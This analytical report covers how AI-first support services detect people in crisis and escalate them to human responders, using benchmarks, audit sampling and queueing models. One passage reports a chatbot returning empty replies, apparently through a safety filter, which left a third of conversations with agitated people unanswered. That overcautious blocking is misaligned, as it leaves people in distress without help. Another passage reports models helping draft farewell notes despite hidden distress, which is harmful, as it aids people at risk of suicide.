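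The paper's other experiment suggests a useful check. It tested whether models recognised short phrases that clinicians regarded as obvious signs of a given problem. One simple method distinguished types of conversation as well as most of the others but recognised only 51% of these phrases. Its good average score hid the gap because some clear ways of expressing a problem rarely appeared in the test conversations.

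The table shows how some of these detectors would perform in the running example, where 3 people in 1,000 are in danger. Rana and colleagues tested their detector, which analyses the sound of a caller's voice, on only 82 calls, 38 of them high priority.

| Detector | Share of real cases in its test | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Positive predictive value in its test | Flags per hour in the example | Share of those flags that are right |
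|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaminathan and colleagues, word filter only | 0.5% | 99% | 9% | 6% | 93 | 3% |
| Swaminathan and colleagues, full system | 0.5% | 98% | 0.26% | 66% | 6 | 53% |
| Broadbent and colleagues | 15% | 62% | 7% | 60% | 73 | 3% |
| Rana and colleagues | 46% | 92% | 9% | 90% | 93 | 3% |

The voice detector's 90% falls to 3% because almost half of its test callers were high priority. The text classifier's flags would take up the whole team's time, and it would still miss one of the three people in danger. These projections are somewhat pessimistic for a general support service, which would probably see fewer false alarms because ordinary contacts on a crisis line sound far more like emergencies than refund requests do. A service can measure its own false alarm rate by running the detector on its conversations for a few weeks before anyone acts on the flags.

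### How well current chatbots recognise a crisis

In many AI-first services, the chatbot itself decides whether to escalate. The most detailed recent test of that judgement is *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Each conversation had its own checklist of things a good reply should do, weighted by importance. The researchers ran 25 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others through every conversation three times, and three AI judges marked the replies. On a sample of 75 conversations, the judges agreed with clinicians slightly more often than the clinicians agreed with one another.

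The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. Models were very good at avoiding harmful or preachy replies and much worse at calming the person down. Longer replies tended to score higher, which helped Muse Spark because its typical reply was more than twice as long as the median model's.

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step that the clinicians had asked for, such as naming a particular crisis service. A review of 200 of these conversations found that the model had suggested some route to a human in 94.5%, though often a generic one, and none in the other 5.5%. Models therefore never pointed to human help in about 2% of the conversations where they fully recognised the crisis. The figure is about 6% if only the final reply counts, because models sometimes mentioned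 help early on but not at the end.

Recognition may be the bigger problem for an AI-first service. The models met every recognition criterion in only about 68% of conversations. Some of the other 32% were probably not misses, because the clinicians disagreed about whether a reply had to name the danger or could simply act on it. Scores also barely changed with the stage of the crisis, from thinking about a plan to acting on it.

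The researchers also showed models their own replies next to replies that met a criterion they had missed. Once told the criterion, the models could usually tell which reply met it, but they still tended to rate their own reply higher. A service therefore shouldn't rely on the chatbot's general sense of what a good reply contains. Having a separate detector read the conversation, and having the software escalate automatically when the detector fires, whatever the chatbot writes, is safer.

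That software also needs to alert a human when the AI returns an empty reply. The model Claude Fable 5 did so in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because of a safety filter, though Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the filter belonged to the developer or to the system they used to reach the model. It left 34% of conversations with increasingly agitated people unanswered, compared with under 1% of those about planning suicide. The next version returned empty replies in 1.7% of attempts.

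Other tests from 2026 had similar results. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published results in August from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of AI models. Recent models almost never encouraged suicide and pointed people to human help much more often than those from 2024. They did worse when the distress was less obvious, and sometimes helped write a farewell note, for example. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Fried and Mills (2026), in *AI safety gaps*, an Axios newsletter. Most people who contact a shop or benefits office want help with a task, so an AI-first service is likely to encounter distress in this less obvious form.

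*K-Bench* (2026) found that leading models assessed several kinds of risk consistently, while weaker ones often didn't ask about risk at all. Rein and colleagues cite a separate test in which ten general-purpose models did best at detection, but none scored above 30 out of 100 on guiding people to human care.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access for its tests. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented the company's own benchmark, developed with more than 80 mental health experts, and argued that most earlier evaluations had concentrated on emergencies. That criticism is fair for this purpose, because everyone in DistressBench is in distress, and a model that treated every customer as a possible suicide would do well on recognition. DistressBench therefore cannot measure false alarms, which determine whether human responders can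 keep up.

### Counting the people the detector missed

False alarms are easy to count because a responder sees each one, but people who needed a human and were missed stay with the AI, and the service may never hear about them. The only direct way to find them is to have trained reviewers read a random sample of conversations that were not escalated.

The sample has to be large because misses are rare. In the running example, 940 conversations an hour end without escalation. If the detector catches 98% of the 3 people in danger each hour, it misses about one person every 17 hours, or one in about 15,700 unescalated conversations.

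A standard shortcut helps. If reviewers read n conversations and find no misses, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. To show that sensitivity is at least s, the reviewers need to read about

n = 3 × (U/F) × s/(1 − s)

conversations without finding a miss. U is the number of unescalated conversations per hour, and F is the number of confirmed urgent cases that the detector finds per hour. Here U is 940 and F is 2.94.

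| Sensitivity to demonstrate | Highest acceptable rate of misses | Conversations to read, with no misses found | Reading time at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 1,280 | 3,800 | 130 hours |
| 90% | 1 in 2,880 | 8,600 | 290 hours |
| 95% | 1 in 6,080 | 18,200 | 610 hours |
| 98% | 1 in 15,700 | 47,000 | 1,570 hours |

Even a good detector can fail this audit by chance. If its true sensitivity is 98%, a sample of 8,600 conversations has about a 40% chance of containing at least one miss. One miss raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, so reviewers would need to read about 13,600 conversations in total to demonstrate 90% sensitivity.

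Reviewers can find misses with less reading by focusing on conversations that the detector scored just below its cut-off. Suppose they read 1,000 from the riskiest-looking 2% of a month's unescalated conversations and 2,000 from the rest. If they find three misses in the first group and none in the second, the best estimate is about 40 misses in the month, or a sensitivity of 98%. But there could still be up to 1,000 misses among the 663,000 conversations in the second group, and sensitivity could then be as low as 67%. This approach is good for improving the detector, but it provides little information about people whom the detector scored as perfectly safe.

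A second detector can narrow the gap. The service could run a different AI model over every conversation, set it to flag generously, and have reviewers check the flags. If they confirm 100 people in danger and the main detector had caught 94 of them, its sensitivity is about 94%, with a margin of error of roughly five points. If the second detector has a 2% false-alarm rate, this would take about 34 hours of conversations, and reviewers would read about 780 of them, compared with 8,600 for the random sample. The estimate will be too high if both models miss the same people who understate their distress, which is likely if the models learned from similar text. A service should use the second detector for regular monitoring and still read a random sample, perhaps spread over several months.

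Reviewers make mistakes too. In DistressBench, clinicians agreed on only 75% of judgements about whether a reply had recognised the crisis. If a reviewer wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 1,000 as urgent, a sample of 8,600 would produce about nine conversations wrongly counted as misses, when the true number of misses was probably zero or one. A second reviewer should read every suspected miss. Reviewers should start with the most recent conversations, because anyone they identify may still be in danger and reachable.

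Audits of this size are too slow to catch a sudden fault. Daily figures don't help much either, because they vary by chance. The telehealth detector's measured sensitivity ranged from 89% to 100% from day to day, but with about 17 crises a day, two misses are enough to explain the lowest figure. The service can catch faults sooner by running a fixed set of scripted conversations through the detector after every software update. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) offers a model for these scripts, using ten fictional users created by clinicians, with four levels of suicide risk, from none to immediate, and three levels of openness about it. The set should include many guarded users and plenty of ordinary customers, so that the service can tell whether an update makes the detector miss more people or flag too many before the queue is affected.

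## Setting the escalation threshold when the queue is long

A detector gives each conversation a score, and the escalation threshold is the score at which the AI must pass the person to a human. The simplest policy keeps this threshold the same however long the queue is. Social media platforms typically choose posts for human review this way, as Lykouris and Weng (2024) explain in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*.

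A load-dependent threshold rises as the human queue gets longer, so the AI keeps more of the easier cases when responders are busy. A third policy also moves the threshold but exempts some people, who join the human queue however long it is. The number of exempt people per hour is the minimum human workload. In the running example, the exemption covers urgent and serious cases, which total 18 an hour at normal demand.

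The table compares the three policies during two surges. The team can handle 72 people an hour.

| Policy | Demand 1.5 times normal (90 escalations an hour, 27 of them urgent or serious) | Demand 4.5 times normal (270 escalations an hour, 81 of them urgent or serious) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Everyone joins, and the queue grows by 18 an hour | Everyone joins, and the queue grows by 198 an hour |
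| Load-dependent threshold | The queue levels off, and at least 18 people an hour stay with the AI | The queue levels off, but at least 9 urgent or serious people an hour stay with the AI |
| Load-dependent threshold with a minimum human workload | The queue levels off, and the people who stay with the AI are all routine cases | All 81 urgent and serious people join, and the queue grows by 9 an hour |

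In the smaller surge, the second and third policies give the same result if the scores are accurate. In the larger surge, no policy works, but the third gives the team only urgent and serious cases.

People who stay with the AI may come back and ask again. If half of them do, the service has to turn down 36 requests an hour instead of 18 to keep the smaller surge within capacity.

### What one more person costs the queue

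How far should the threshold rise? Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, derive a rule by comparing the two things the service can do with a new case. Let L(s) be the expected loss if the AI handles a case with score s, h the cost of a human's time, and V(q) the expected total of all future costs when q people are already with responders or waiting for them. Leaving the case with the AI costs L(s) + V(q). Escalating it costs h + V(q + 1), because the queue is now one person longer. The service should therefore escalate when

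L(s) ≥ h + [V(q + 1) − V(q)]

The term in brackets is the extra delay that one more person causes for everyone. Because L(s) rises with the score, each queue length has a single threshold under the rule, and a service can store these thresholds in a lookup table.

An additional person makes the queue one longer until it next empties, so the total waiting they add equals the time the queue takes to clear. In the running example, the team has spare capacity for 12 people an hour at normal demand, so the queue shrinks by one every 5 minutes on average. Someone who joins sixth in line adds 30 minutes of waiting, of which 5 are their own and 25 fall on the people who arrive behind them. Someone who joins twentieth adds 100 minutes. The threshold has to rise as the queue grows, because a longer queue takes longer to clear and each person added to it delays more of the people who arrive later.

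Suppose that a routine customer loses two hours when the AI gets their problem wrong, and that the service counts a 20-minute conversation with a responder as a cost of 20 minutes. If the score is the chance that the AI fails, the AI should escalate someone who would be nth in line when

score × 120 ≥ 20 + 5n

If a responder is free, the threshold is a 17% chance that the AI will fail. It rises to 50% for someone who would be eighth in line, and from twentieth place on, the AI should escalate a routine case only if it is certain to fail. These thresholds are slightly too strict, because turning people away also clears the queue faster.

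Wang and Rachev assume that tasks arrive at a steady average rate, so the rule needs only the queue's length. In a surge, the length alone is not enough. In the three-hour surge to 90 escalations an hour, the queue takes seven and a half hours to clear, so the first person to wait adds seven and a half hours to the total waiting time. Someone who joins at the peak, behind more than 50 others, adds only four and a half hours. A service that expects high demand to continue should therefore raise the threshold for routine cases at the start, while the queue is still short.

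The extra delay can outweigh a possible emergency. Suppose the service treats one missed emergency as equal to 50 hours of waiting. For a person with a one-in-ten chance of being in danger, the expected loss is five hours, so at the start of that surge the rule would leave them with the AI. The service could give emergencies a much higher value, but it would have to guess how high is enough for every possible surge. A minimum human workload is easier to explain and test, and it doesn't depend on how anyone weighs danger against waiting. However, it protects only the people the detector flags, so someone in danger with a low score can still be left with the AI.

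### When the AI becomes less reliable

A faulty update or a rule change can make the AI wrong more often at the same score. Wang and Rachev call this reliability drift and show that it has two opposing effects on the threshold. Leaving a case with the AI becomes riskier, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But if the drift lasts, more cases will need a human in the coming hours, so each place in the queue becomes more valuable, which is a reason to raise it.

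Suppose a fault doubles the expected loss at every score, from 120 to 240 minutes times the score. It also raises arrivals at the human queue from 60 to 68 an hour, which cuts spare capacity from 12 to 4 an hour. The queue then takes 15 minutes per person to clear instead of 5.

| Place in line | Waiting added, normal AI | Threshold, normal AI | Waiting added, faulty AI | Threshold, faulty AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
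| A responder is free | about 0 | 17% | about 0 | 8% |
| 4th | 20 min | 33% | 60 min | 33% |
| 8th | 40 min | 50% | 120 min | 58% |
| 12th | 60 min | 67% | 180 min | 83% |
| 20th | 100 min | 100% | 300 min | no routine case qualifies |

When responders are free, the fault halves the escalation threshold. A queue raises the threshold, and with four people in line the two effects cancel. With a longer queue, the threshold for routine cases is higher than before the fault, even though the AI is doing more damage.

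Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls during a fault if the smallest rise in expected loss across all scores is at least as large as the largest rise in the cost of a place in the queue across all queue lengths. Their own simulation probably doesn't meet this condition. Its expected loss at score s is 50s² normally and 100s² during a fault, so the loss doesn't rise at a score of zero, and the condition holds only if a fault doesn't raise that cost at any queue length. The threshold still fell in the simulation, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. However, their advice to "flood the queue" as soon as monitoring detects drift goes further than the proof.

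That advice would be especially risky during a fault like the one in the forecasting example, which raised escalations to 108 an hour. The queue wouldn't clear until someone fixed the AI. In that position, a service should lower the threshold for anything that might be urgent or serious, since the AI's judgement is suspect, and raise it for routine requests to make room.

### The limit that no threshold can move

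Raising the threshold shortens the queue, but raising it too far leaves the AI with people it can't safely handle. Wang and Rachev use this limit to work out how much human capacity a service needs. For each state of the AI, normal or faulty, the service sets the highest threshold that keeps expected losses within its tolerance. The cases above that threshold are the minimum human workload for that state. If the average of these workloads, weighted by how often each state occurs, is below the team's capacity, the service can hold the threshold at its highest safe level and the queue stays finite. If the average exceeds capacity, no safe threshold keeps the queue finite, because every safe policy sends the team more work than it can finish.

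In the running example, 18 people with urgent or serious needs arrive each hour and the team can handle 72, so they alone would fill its capacity when demand reaches four times its normal level. That estimate is optimistic because it uses the average conversation length of 20 minutes. If urgent and serious conversations take about 32 minutes, as in the staffing example, they fill 9.5 of the team's 24 hours of work each hour at normal demand, and would fill all 24 at about two and a half times normal demand.

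False alarms further reduce the surge the team can handle. A detector with a 2% false-alarm rate wrongly flags about 23 people an hour as urgent, so with the 12 serious cases the team must take at least 35 people an hour. At 20 minutes each, the team reaches capacity at about twice normal demand. A more accurate detector would therefore let the team handle a larger surge, much as extra responders would.

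How the service defines the minimum matters just as much. About 20 of the 60 people escalated each hour asked for a human at once. If the service protects all of them and none are among the urgent and serious cases, the minimum rises from 18 to 38. Offering an appointment within one business day, as California's rule allows, would keep routine requests out of the minimum during a surge without refusing them.

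The result is limited as a planning guide because it uses a long-run average, which hides bad hours just as an average forecast does. A minimum that exceeds capacity only during faults can pass the test, even though the queue will grow throughout every fault.

A finite queue can also be far too slow. The target for urgent cases is to answer 95% of people within two minutes. Taking people in order of arrival, the 24 responders can meet that target for only about 52 people an hour. With the minimum of 18 people an hour at normal demand, the team would start to miss the target when demand reached about 2.9 times normal. With the 2% false-alarm rate, it would start to miss the target at about 1.5 times normal.

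Once the minimum demand on responders exceeds their capacity, adjusting the escalation threshold won't help. Wang and Rachev see only two remedies, adding staff or turning people away at the source. A crisis line or benefits office can't reasonably turn people away, so it needs reserve responders ready before demand gets that high. A service should calculate its limit in advance and call in the reserves when demand reaches it.

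### How much a moving threshold saves

Wang and Rachev's simulation puts the saving at 55%, but the figure doesn't survive a check against the paper's own settings. Ten tasks a minute arrive at a content moderation desk, with risk scores that average 0.29. Five reviewers each finish 1.2 tasks a minute. A review costs 2, and each task waiting or under review costs 0.5 a minute. Faults begin after about 20 minutes of normal running and last about five. The paper reports these results:

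| Threshold | Cost, on average | Tasks waiting or under review, on average | Share of severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Moves with the queue only | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Moves with the queue and with faults | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

The paper gives the team's capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, but five reviewers at 1.2 tasks each can finish only 6. The fixed threshold used for comparison is a bigger problem. The paper says it builds up "massive queues" when tasks arrive in bursts, yet reports an average queue of only 0.22 tasks, including those under review. A queue that short means reviewers receive only about 2.6% of tasks, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.64. With the stated settings, that threshold would cost about 57 a minute, close to the reported 58.37. The paper is therefore comparing against a rule that sends reviewers almost nothing,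 which also explains the severe errors.

A well-chosen fixed threshold does far better. At 0.27, reviewers receive 49% of the tasks, the average queue is about 6.5, and the total cost is about 22 a minute, which is lower than the 26.05 reported for the optimal policy. This would be impossible if both figures came from the same settings, because the optimal policy could hold its threshold at 0.27. Either the simulation used different settings from those in the paper, or it didn't find the best policy. A capacity of 7.5 wouldn't explain the discrepancy, because it would lower the fixed threshold's cost further.

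Even if no task waited for a reviewer, the cost under the stated settings would be about 19 a minute. A moving threshold could therefore cost at most about 14% less than the best fixed one.

The proofs don't depend on the simulation, so the argument for a rising threshold still stands. But average demand in the simulation never changes, and a fixed threshold works best when demand is steady. A moving threshold is more useful when demand varies. In the running example, a fixed threshold that works well at 60 escalations an hour lets the queue grow indefinitely at 90. Lykouris and Weng's model allows both arrivals and the number of reviewers to vary over time, and in their simulations a load-dependent rule did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

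### Other ways to relieve the queue

The service can offer something between what the AI has already tried and a full conversation with a human. Dada and colleagues model a gatekeeper who has just failed to solve a customer's problem and can either try something else or pass the customer to an expert. Each further attempt takes a known time and has a known chance of success. A human gatekeeper should pass customers on sooner if new ones are arriving, but has more reason to keep trying if the expert is busy.

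Simple rules work well in this model. Dada and colleagues studied rules that set how many attempts the gatekeeper makes before transferring a customer, depending on how busy both sides are. They tested these rules on 1.2 million randomly generated problems of each size. Such a rule was the best possible policy in more than 95% of the problems, and the average loss from using one was at most 0.006%. In a version with a waiting room for six customers, the gatekeeper did nearly as well as possible by transferring after a failed first attempt whenever the room was at least half full.

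Customers don't queue for an AI gatekeeper, so Dada and colleagues conclude that it should use all its attempts before transferring the customer, whatever the load. Many services will have their AI transfer people earlier than that, to spare them repeated failures. The same paper's result for human gatekeepers suggests that, when responders are busy, such an AI could first try a second explanation or check the account again, since running it longer costs almost nothing. This makes sense only for routine cases, and only briefly, because many people in Parloa's poll said they would soon give up on an automated system.

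Responders can also have shorter conversations when the queue is long. *Joint Service Depth and Priority Design in Queueing Systems* (2026) mentions this as a natural response but analyses a simpler policy. Customers who arrive when the expected workload is below a limit get the normal service for their type, and everyone else leaves immediately. This cut-off reduced congestion and improved overall welfare compared with a policy that ignored the queue.

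Shorter conversations could cover most of the shortfall in the running example. At 1.5 times normal demand, the team is short six hours of responder time each hour. Cutting the 63 routine conversations from 15 minutes to 10 would recover about five and a quarter of those hours. The saving disappears if rushed customers come back, so responders should leave out small talk and optional advice but still solve the problem.

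### Learning the threshold from experience

The rule needs two things that no service knows at first: how much a human adds at each score, and what a place in the queue costs at each length. Hu, Li and Wager (2025), in *Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems*, show how to estimate both from past records. They arrive independently at a rule of the same form as Wang and Rachev's. A person with characteristics x who arrives when k people are waiting should get the scarce service when

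τ(x, k) > c_k

Here τ is the direct benefit to that person, and c_k is the expected harm to later arrivals from admitting one more person at that queue length. If we checked only whether the person would benefit despite the current wait, people who gain very little would still join and crowd out later arrivals who would gain a lot.

Their method first estimates τ with standard software for measuring how treatment effects differ between people. It then calculates c_k iteratively over queue lengths alone, which requires much less data than treating every combination of person and queue as a separate case.

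The method needs records in which, at every queue length, some people of each kind were escalated and others were not. No responsible service will have left a good share of its urgent cases with the AI, so the method can learn thresholds only for cases outside the minimum human workload. The method also assumes that conditions stay the same over time, so thresholds learned in ordinary months may be wrong in a surge, when different people arrive with different problems.

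Even for routine cases, simply comparing people who got a human with people who didn't would be misleading, because the AI escalates the harder cases. The same problem arises in intensive care. *ICU Admission Control* used more than 190,000 hospital stays to estimate how much worse patients fared when doctors didn't admit them to intensive care. Doctors admit the sickest patients, so the study relied on operational conditions at the hospital, which affect admission but are largely unrelated to how ill a patient is. Two equally ill patients may receive different care because one arrived when the unit was full. Units are often nearly full. In *Association Among ICU Congestion, ICU Admission Decision, and Patient Outcomes*, which covers 70,133 stays at 15 hospitals, a third of patients came in when more than 90% of intensive care beds were occupied.

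A load-dependent threshold creates a natural experiment. Two customers with a score of 40% may get different treatment because one arrived ten minutes after a rush. The service can compare how often escalated and non-escalated customers return with the same problem, ideally among those who arrived in the same hour of the week.

Learning while the service runs is also difficult, because the AI finds out whether it was wrong only in the cases that a human sees. When the threshold rises in a surge, responders stop seeing cases with middling scores, and the service loses the evidence it needs to tell whether the new threshold is too high. Lykouris and Weng solve this by sending some posts to reviewers just to get their judgement. These posts go ahead of the others, but only one can be in the queue at a time, so the team loses little capacity. A support service could do the same with routine conversations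 that score below the threshold.

*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a method that gives each human or AI agent a target share of the work and keeps a running count of how far each has exceeded it. The higher an agent's count, the better it must match the next task to receive it. Every agent with a positive target keeps getting some tasks, so the system keeps learning about all of them. But the count doesn't include the number of people waiting, so it could look normal in a surge while the queue grew.

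Montanari and colleagues use the actual queue. For each type of request, their rule turns the chatbot on when

r × p × Q ≥ V

where Q is the number of people waiting for a human with that type of request, p is the chatbot's chance of solving it, r is the cost of leaving such a request unresolved, and V sets how much the service cares about chatbot costs compared with congestion. Below that level, people go straight to the human queue. The rule starts with optimistic estimates of p and corrects them as results come in. Over T arrivals, its extra cost compared with a policy that knew everything in advance grows only slightly faster than the square root of T, so the extra cost per person shrinks over time.

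The guarantee allows waits too long for a support service, because the paper counts a queue as stable if its length grows more slowly than time. The proof sets V to the square root of T, which is about 173 for 30,000 arrivals. In one of the paper's simulated request types, p is 0.82 and r is 2.3, so once the estimates have settled, the chatbot switches on only when about 92 people are waiting. The model also assumes that the human agent has spare capacity once the chatbot does all it can, so it doesn't cover a surge that exceeds capacity. It assumes that everyone the chatbot fails to help joins the human queue, and it sets no minimum human workload for urgent cases.

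For now, a table of thresholds set by hand is safer. A service can start with thresholds like those calculated above, fix the minimum human workload separately, and use learning methods to adjust only the routine thresholds, within limits staff choose.

### A human at noon but not at night

Suppose two people ask a benefits office the same question about a rent payment and get the same score. One asks at noon and talks to a human, while the other asks at eight in the evening and gets only the AI. The second person can reasonably complain that nothing about their case justified the difference.

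*Individual Fairness in Prophet Inequalities* (2022) describes the same complaint in hiring. An employer who interviews candidates one at a time does best by starting with a high standard and lowering it as fewer candidates remain. A weak candidate then has a chance only if they interview late. The paper defines time-independent fairness, under which a person's chance of selection doesn't depend on when they arrive.

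*Time Fairness in Online Knapsack Problems* (2023) applies this standard to a system that must accept or reject items one by one to fill a limited space. It finds that a system meeting the strict standard essentially cannot guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the best possible, even with reasonable advance information. Unlike space in a knapsack, responders become free again, so a service can meet the standard by keeping its threshold fixed. But a fixed threshold strict enough for a fourfold surge would let through only the 18 urgent and serious people an hour on a normal day. Responders would be busy a quarter of the time, while 42 people an hour who could have talked to them stayed with the AI.

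A looser fixed threshold also treats people unequally, because who reaches a responder then depends on the queue. At the Chinese crisis line site that Zhang and Ouyang studied, callers were far less likely to reach an operator in the evening or overnight than during the day. A load-dependent threshold at least lets the service choose which cases miss out, so that it doesn't depend on who hangs up first.

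The objection is much stronger when the difference is predictable, because people who make contact in the evening can differ from those who do so during the day, as they did at that site. If the threshold rises every evening because the service schedules too few evening staff, the same groups will get less human help week after week, and the higher threshold will hide the staff shortage by keeping the queue short. A service should schedule enough responders to keep the threshold at its usual level on an ordinary evening, and raise it only for surges it couldn't predict. It should also report how often it raised the threshold at each hour of the day, alongside the waiting times.

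Looser standards of fairness allow the threshold to move somewhat. *Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (2018) lets treatment change over time as long as it only becomes more generous. That wouldn't work for a support queue, because once the threshold had come down on a quiet morning, it could never rise again for a surge. *Grace Period is All You Need* (2024) discusses a more practical standard, under which people who arrive at similar times should receive similar treatment. A service can meet it by raising the threshold in small steps, so that two people who arrive a minute apart face almost the same one. Raising it gradually lengthens the queue only slightly. At 90 escalations an hour, each ten-minute delay adds about three people.

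The service should keep the strict standard for urgent and serious cases, and the minimum human workload does this by applying the same threshold at every hour. However, it only guarantees these people a place in the queue, so someone in danger at midnight may still be behind a dozen people with refund questions.

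## Deciding who is answered first

The simplest rule for the human queue is first come, first served, but it ignores urgency. A priority queue groups people by urgency, and each responder who becomes free takes the person who has waited longest in the most urgent group with anyone waiting. Responders don't interrupt a conversation to take a more urgent one.

### What sorting does to the waits

The mean wait for class k, with class 1 the most urgent, is

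W_k = [C/(cμ)] / ((1 − σ_{k−1})(1 − σ_k))

Here σ_k is the utilisation due to classes 1 to k, and σ_0 is 0. The formula comes from *Waiting Times in the Non-Preemptive Priority M/M/C Queue* (1985), and Technion's lecture notes *Recitation 13* give a short proof.

The numerator is the chance that every responder is busy, multiplied by the average time until one of them finishes. When demand is 15% above normal, that is 0.774 × 50 seconds, or 39 seconds, for every class. Dividing by 1 − σ_k adds the time spent waiting behind people of the same or a higher class already in line. Dividing by 1 − σ_{k−1} adds the time spent waiting behind more urgent people who arrive later.

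At that level of demand, 6.9 urgent, 13.8 serious and 48.3 routine people reach the queue each hour, and the team can handle 72 an hour. So σ_1 is 0.096, σ_2 is 0.29 and σ_3 is 0.96. Urgent people wait 39/0.904 = 43 seconds on average. Serious people wait 39/(0.904 × 0.7125), or about a minute. Routine people wait 39/(0.7125 × 0.0417), or about 22 minutes.

| Conversations per hour | Everyone, in order of arrival | Urgent | Serious | Routine |
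|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 min | 16 s | 22 s | 2 min |
| 1,150 | 15.5 min | 43 s | 1 min | 22 min |
| 1,500 for three hours | 45 min for those who join at the end | 57 s | 1.5 min | 1 hour for those who join at the end |

Urgent people wait hardly any longer even when demand exceeds capacity, because they compete only with one another for the next free responder. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, modelled software that moves suspicious medical scans to the front of a radiologist's list, and likewise found that sorting helps most in busy, short-staffed settings. At normal demand, sorting by urgency adds only about half a minute to routine people's wait, so a service can leave it on all the time.

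Sorting people by urgency also reduces the number of responders needed. With priorities, the 24 responders answer 97% of urgent people within two minutes at normal demand, which meets the 95% target. The team would need 27 responders if it answered people in order of arrival. When demand is 15% higher, the share answered in time with priorities falls to 91%. Two more responders would restore it, compared with seven if everyone waited in one line.

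However, sorting doesn't shorten the average wait. Technion's notes prove a conservation law, under which the waits of all classes, weighted by the work each class brings, add up to the same total whatever order the responders choose. At 1,150 conversations an hour, sorting saves urgent and serious people about 300 minutes of waiting in total every hour, and adds about the same total for the 48 routine people, who each wait about six minutes longer.

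The notes also show which order does the least harm overall if each minute of waiting does a fixed amount of harm to people in a given class. The service should divide that amount by the class's mean handling time and first answer the class with the highest result. If an urgent conversation takes 32 minutes and a routine one 15, urgent people should go first as long as a minute of waiting harms them more than about twice as much as it harms routine people. At a shop, where the harm is similar for everyone, the same rule puts quick questions first. The rule assumes that each extra minute does equal harm, so it doesn't suit a benefits applicant whose claim lapses at midnight.

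Using priority classes at all matters more than having many of them. If the service merged the urgent and serious classes at 1,150 conversations an hour, everyone in them would wait 54 seconds, only 11 seconds longer than urgent people wait when the classes are separate. Separating them becomes important only when the two classes together nearly fill the team's capacity.

On a small team, sorting can't help an urgent person who arrives while every responder is busy. With three busy responders on a night shift, one finishes only about every seven minutes. The service could let a responder pause a conversation, though Khokhar, O'Reilly and Turner (2026), in *Waiting time analysis in a finite-capacity multi-server systems with dynamic priorities*, cite researchers who consider this unreasonable where interruptions are harmful. Pausing a refund chat does little harm, so a night team should probably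 do it when someone urgent is waiting.

### When the label is wrong

Suppose someone with an urgent need asks for a human, but the service puts them in the routine class because they seem to be writing about a refund. They wait 22 minutes on average instead of 43 seconds. That is also longer than the 15.5 minutes they would have waited if the service had answered everyone in order of arrival.

To see when this outweighs the benefit to other urgent people, let m be the share of urgent people labelled routine. Their average wait is 0.7 minutes for those labelled correctly and 21.7 for those missed, so sorting stops helping when

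0.7 × (1 − m) + 21.7 × m = 15.5

which gives m = 70%. That treats the class sizes as fixed. In fact each missed person leaves the urgent class, so fewer people overtake the routine line and it moves slightly faster, which raises the break-even point to about 78%. The table allows for this.

| Urgent people labelled routine | Average wait of all urgent people |
|---|---|
| None | 43 s |
| 2% | 1.1 min |
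| 20% | 4.8 min |
| 50% | 10.5 min |
| 78% | 15.5 min, the same as with no sorting |

Even a fairly poor detector therefore helps urgent people on average, but the same people, such as those who play down their distress, may lose out each time.

False alarms do much less damage to urgent people. If the detector moved 20 of the 48 routine people into the urgent class each hour, the urgent wait would rise from 43 seconds to 62, and the remaining routine people would wait 36 minutes instead of 22. A service can therefore lean toward marking people already in the queue as urgent, but a false alarm that adds someone to the queue takes up additional responder time.

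Flagging more people as urgent helps only up to a point, and a detector can harm urgent people it wasn't built to find. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) simulated one radiologist reading brain scans, with software that moved suspected blocked arteries to the front of the queue. Patients with a blocked artery gained most when the software wrongly flagged about 20% of other scans, and less beyond that. Patients with a type of brain bleed, which the software didn't look for, waited up to 15 minutes longer at that setting and about 50 minutes longer when it flagged many more. These effects are largest with a single radiologist, but a support service could make the same mistake. If its detector recognises only talk of suicide, a rush of suicidal callers will make someone hiding from a violent partner wait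 longer.

*When AI Listens First* (2026) models a helpline where an AI screens callers and escalates some of them. In the model, more accurate triage doesn't necessarily improve results once congestion and callers hanging up are taken into account. One possible reason is that a detector that finds more people in need lengthens the wait for other callers, and some of them leave.

### Crisis Text Line's triage

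Crisis Text Line is the best-known crisis service that sorts its queue, and nearly all public information about its system comes from the organisation itself. *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, from July 2017, describes the method the service used from its launch in 2013. Staff chose 50 words, including "die" and "suicide", mostly by instinct. If any appeared in someone's opening messages, the conversation turned orange on the counsellors' screens and went to the top of the queue. The list flagged people who wrote that they were *not* suicidal and missed people who described immediate danger in other words.

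The replacement was a statistical model that also read only the first few messages. It learned which words and phrases were typical of texters whom counsellors had rated as high-risk after the conversation. On more than 45,000 new conversations, it produced 52% fewer false alarms than the word list, and its miss rate was 13% lower. The post doesn't give the miss rates, so the fall could be from 30% to 26% or from 10% to 8.7%. Crisis Text Line's follow-up post, *Detecting Crisis*, describes a later neural-network version that identified 86% of people at severe and imminent risk.

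The organisation's evidence from surges consists of response times:

- In the two days after the US election of November 2016, volume rose fourfold, and high-risk texters waited 39 seconds on average, as the chief data scientist told Caring's *A text for help*.
- On December 1, 2017, a viral Instagram post brought record volume. A counsellor answered one texter who reported an overdose within 20 seconds, and emergency services reached that person within an hour.
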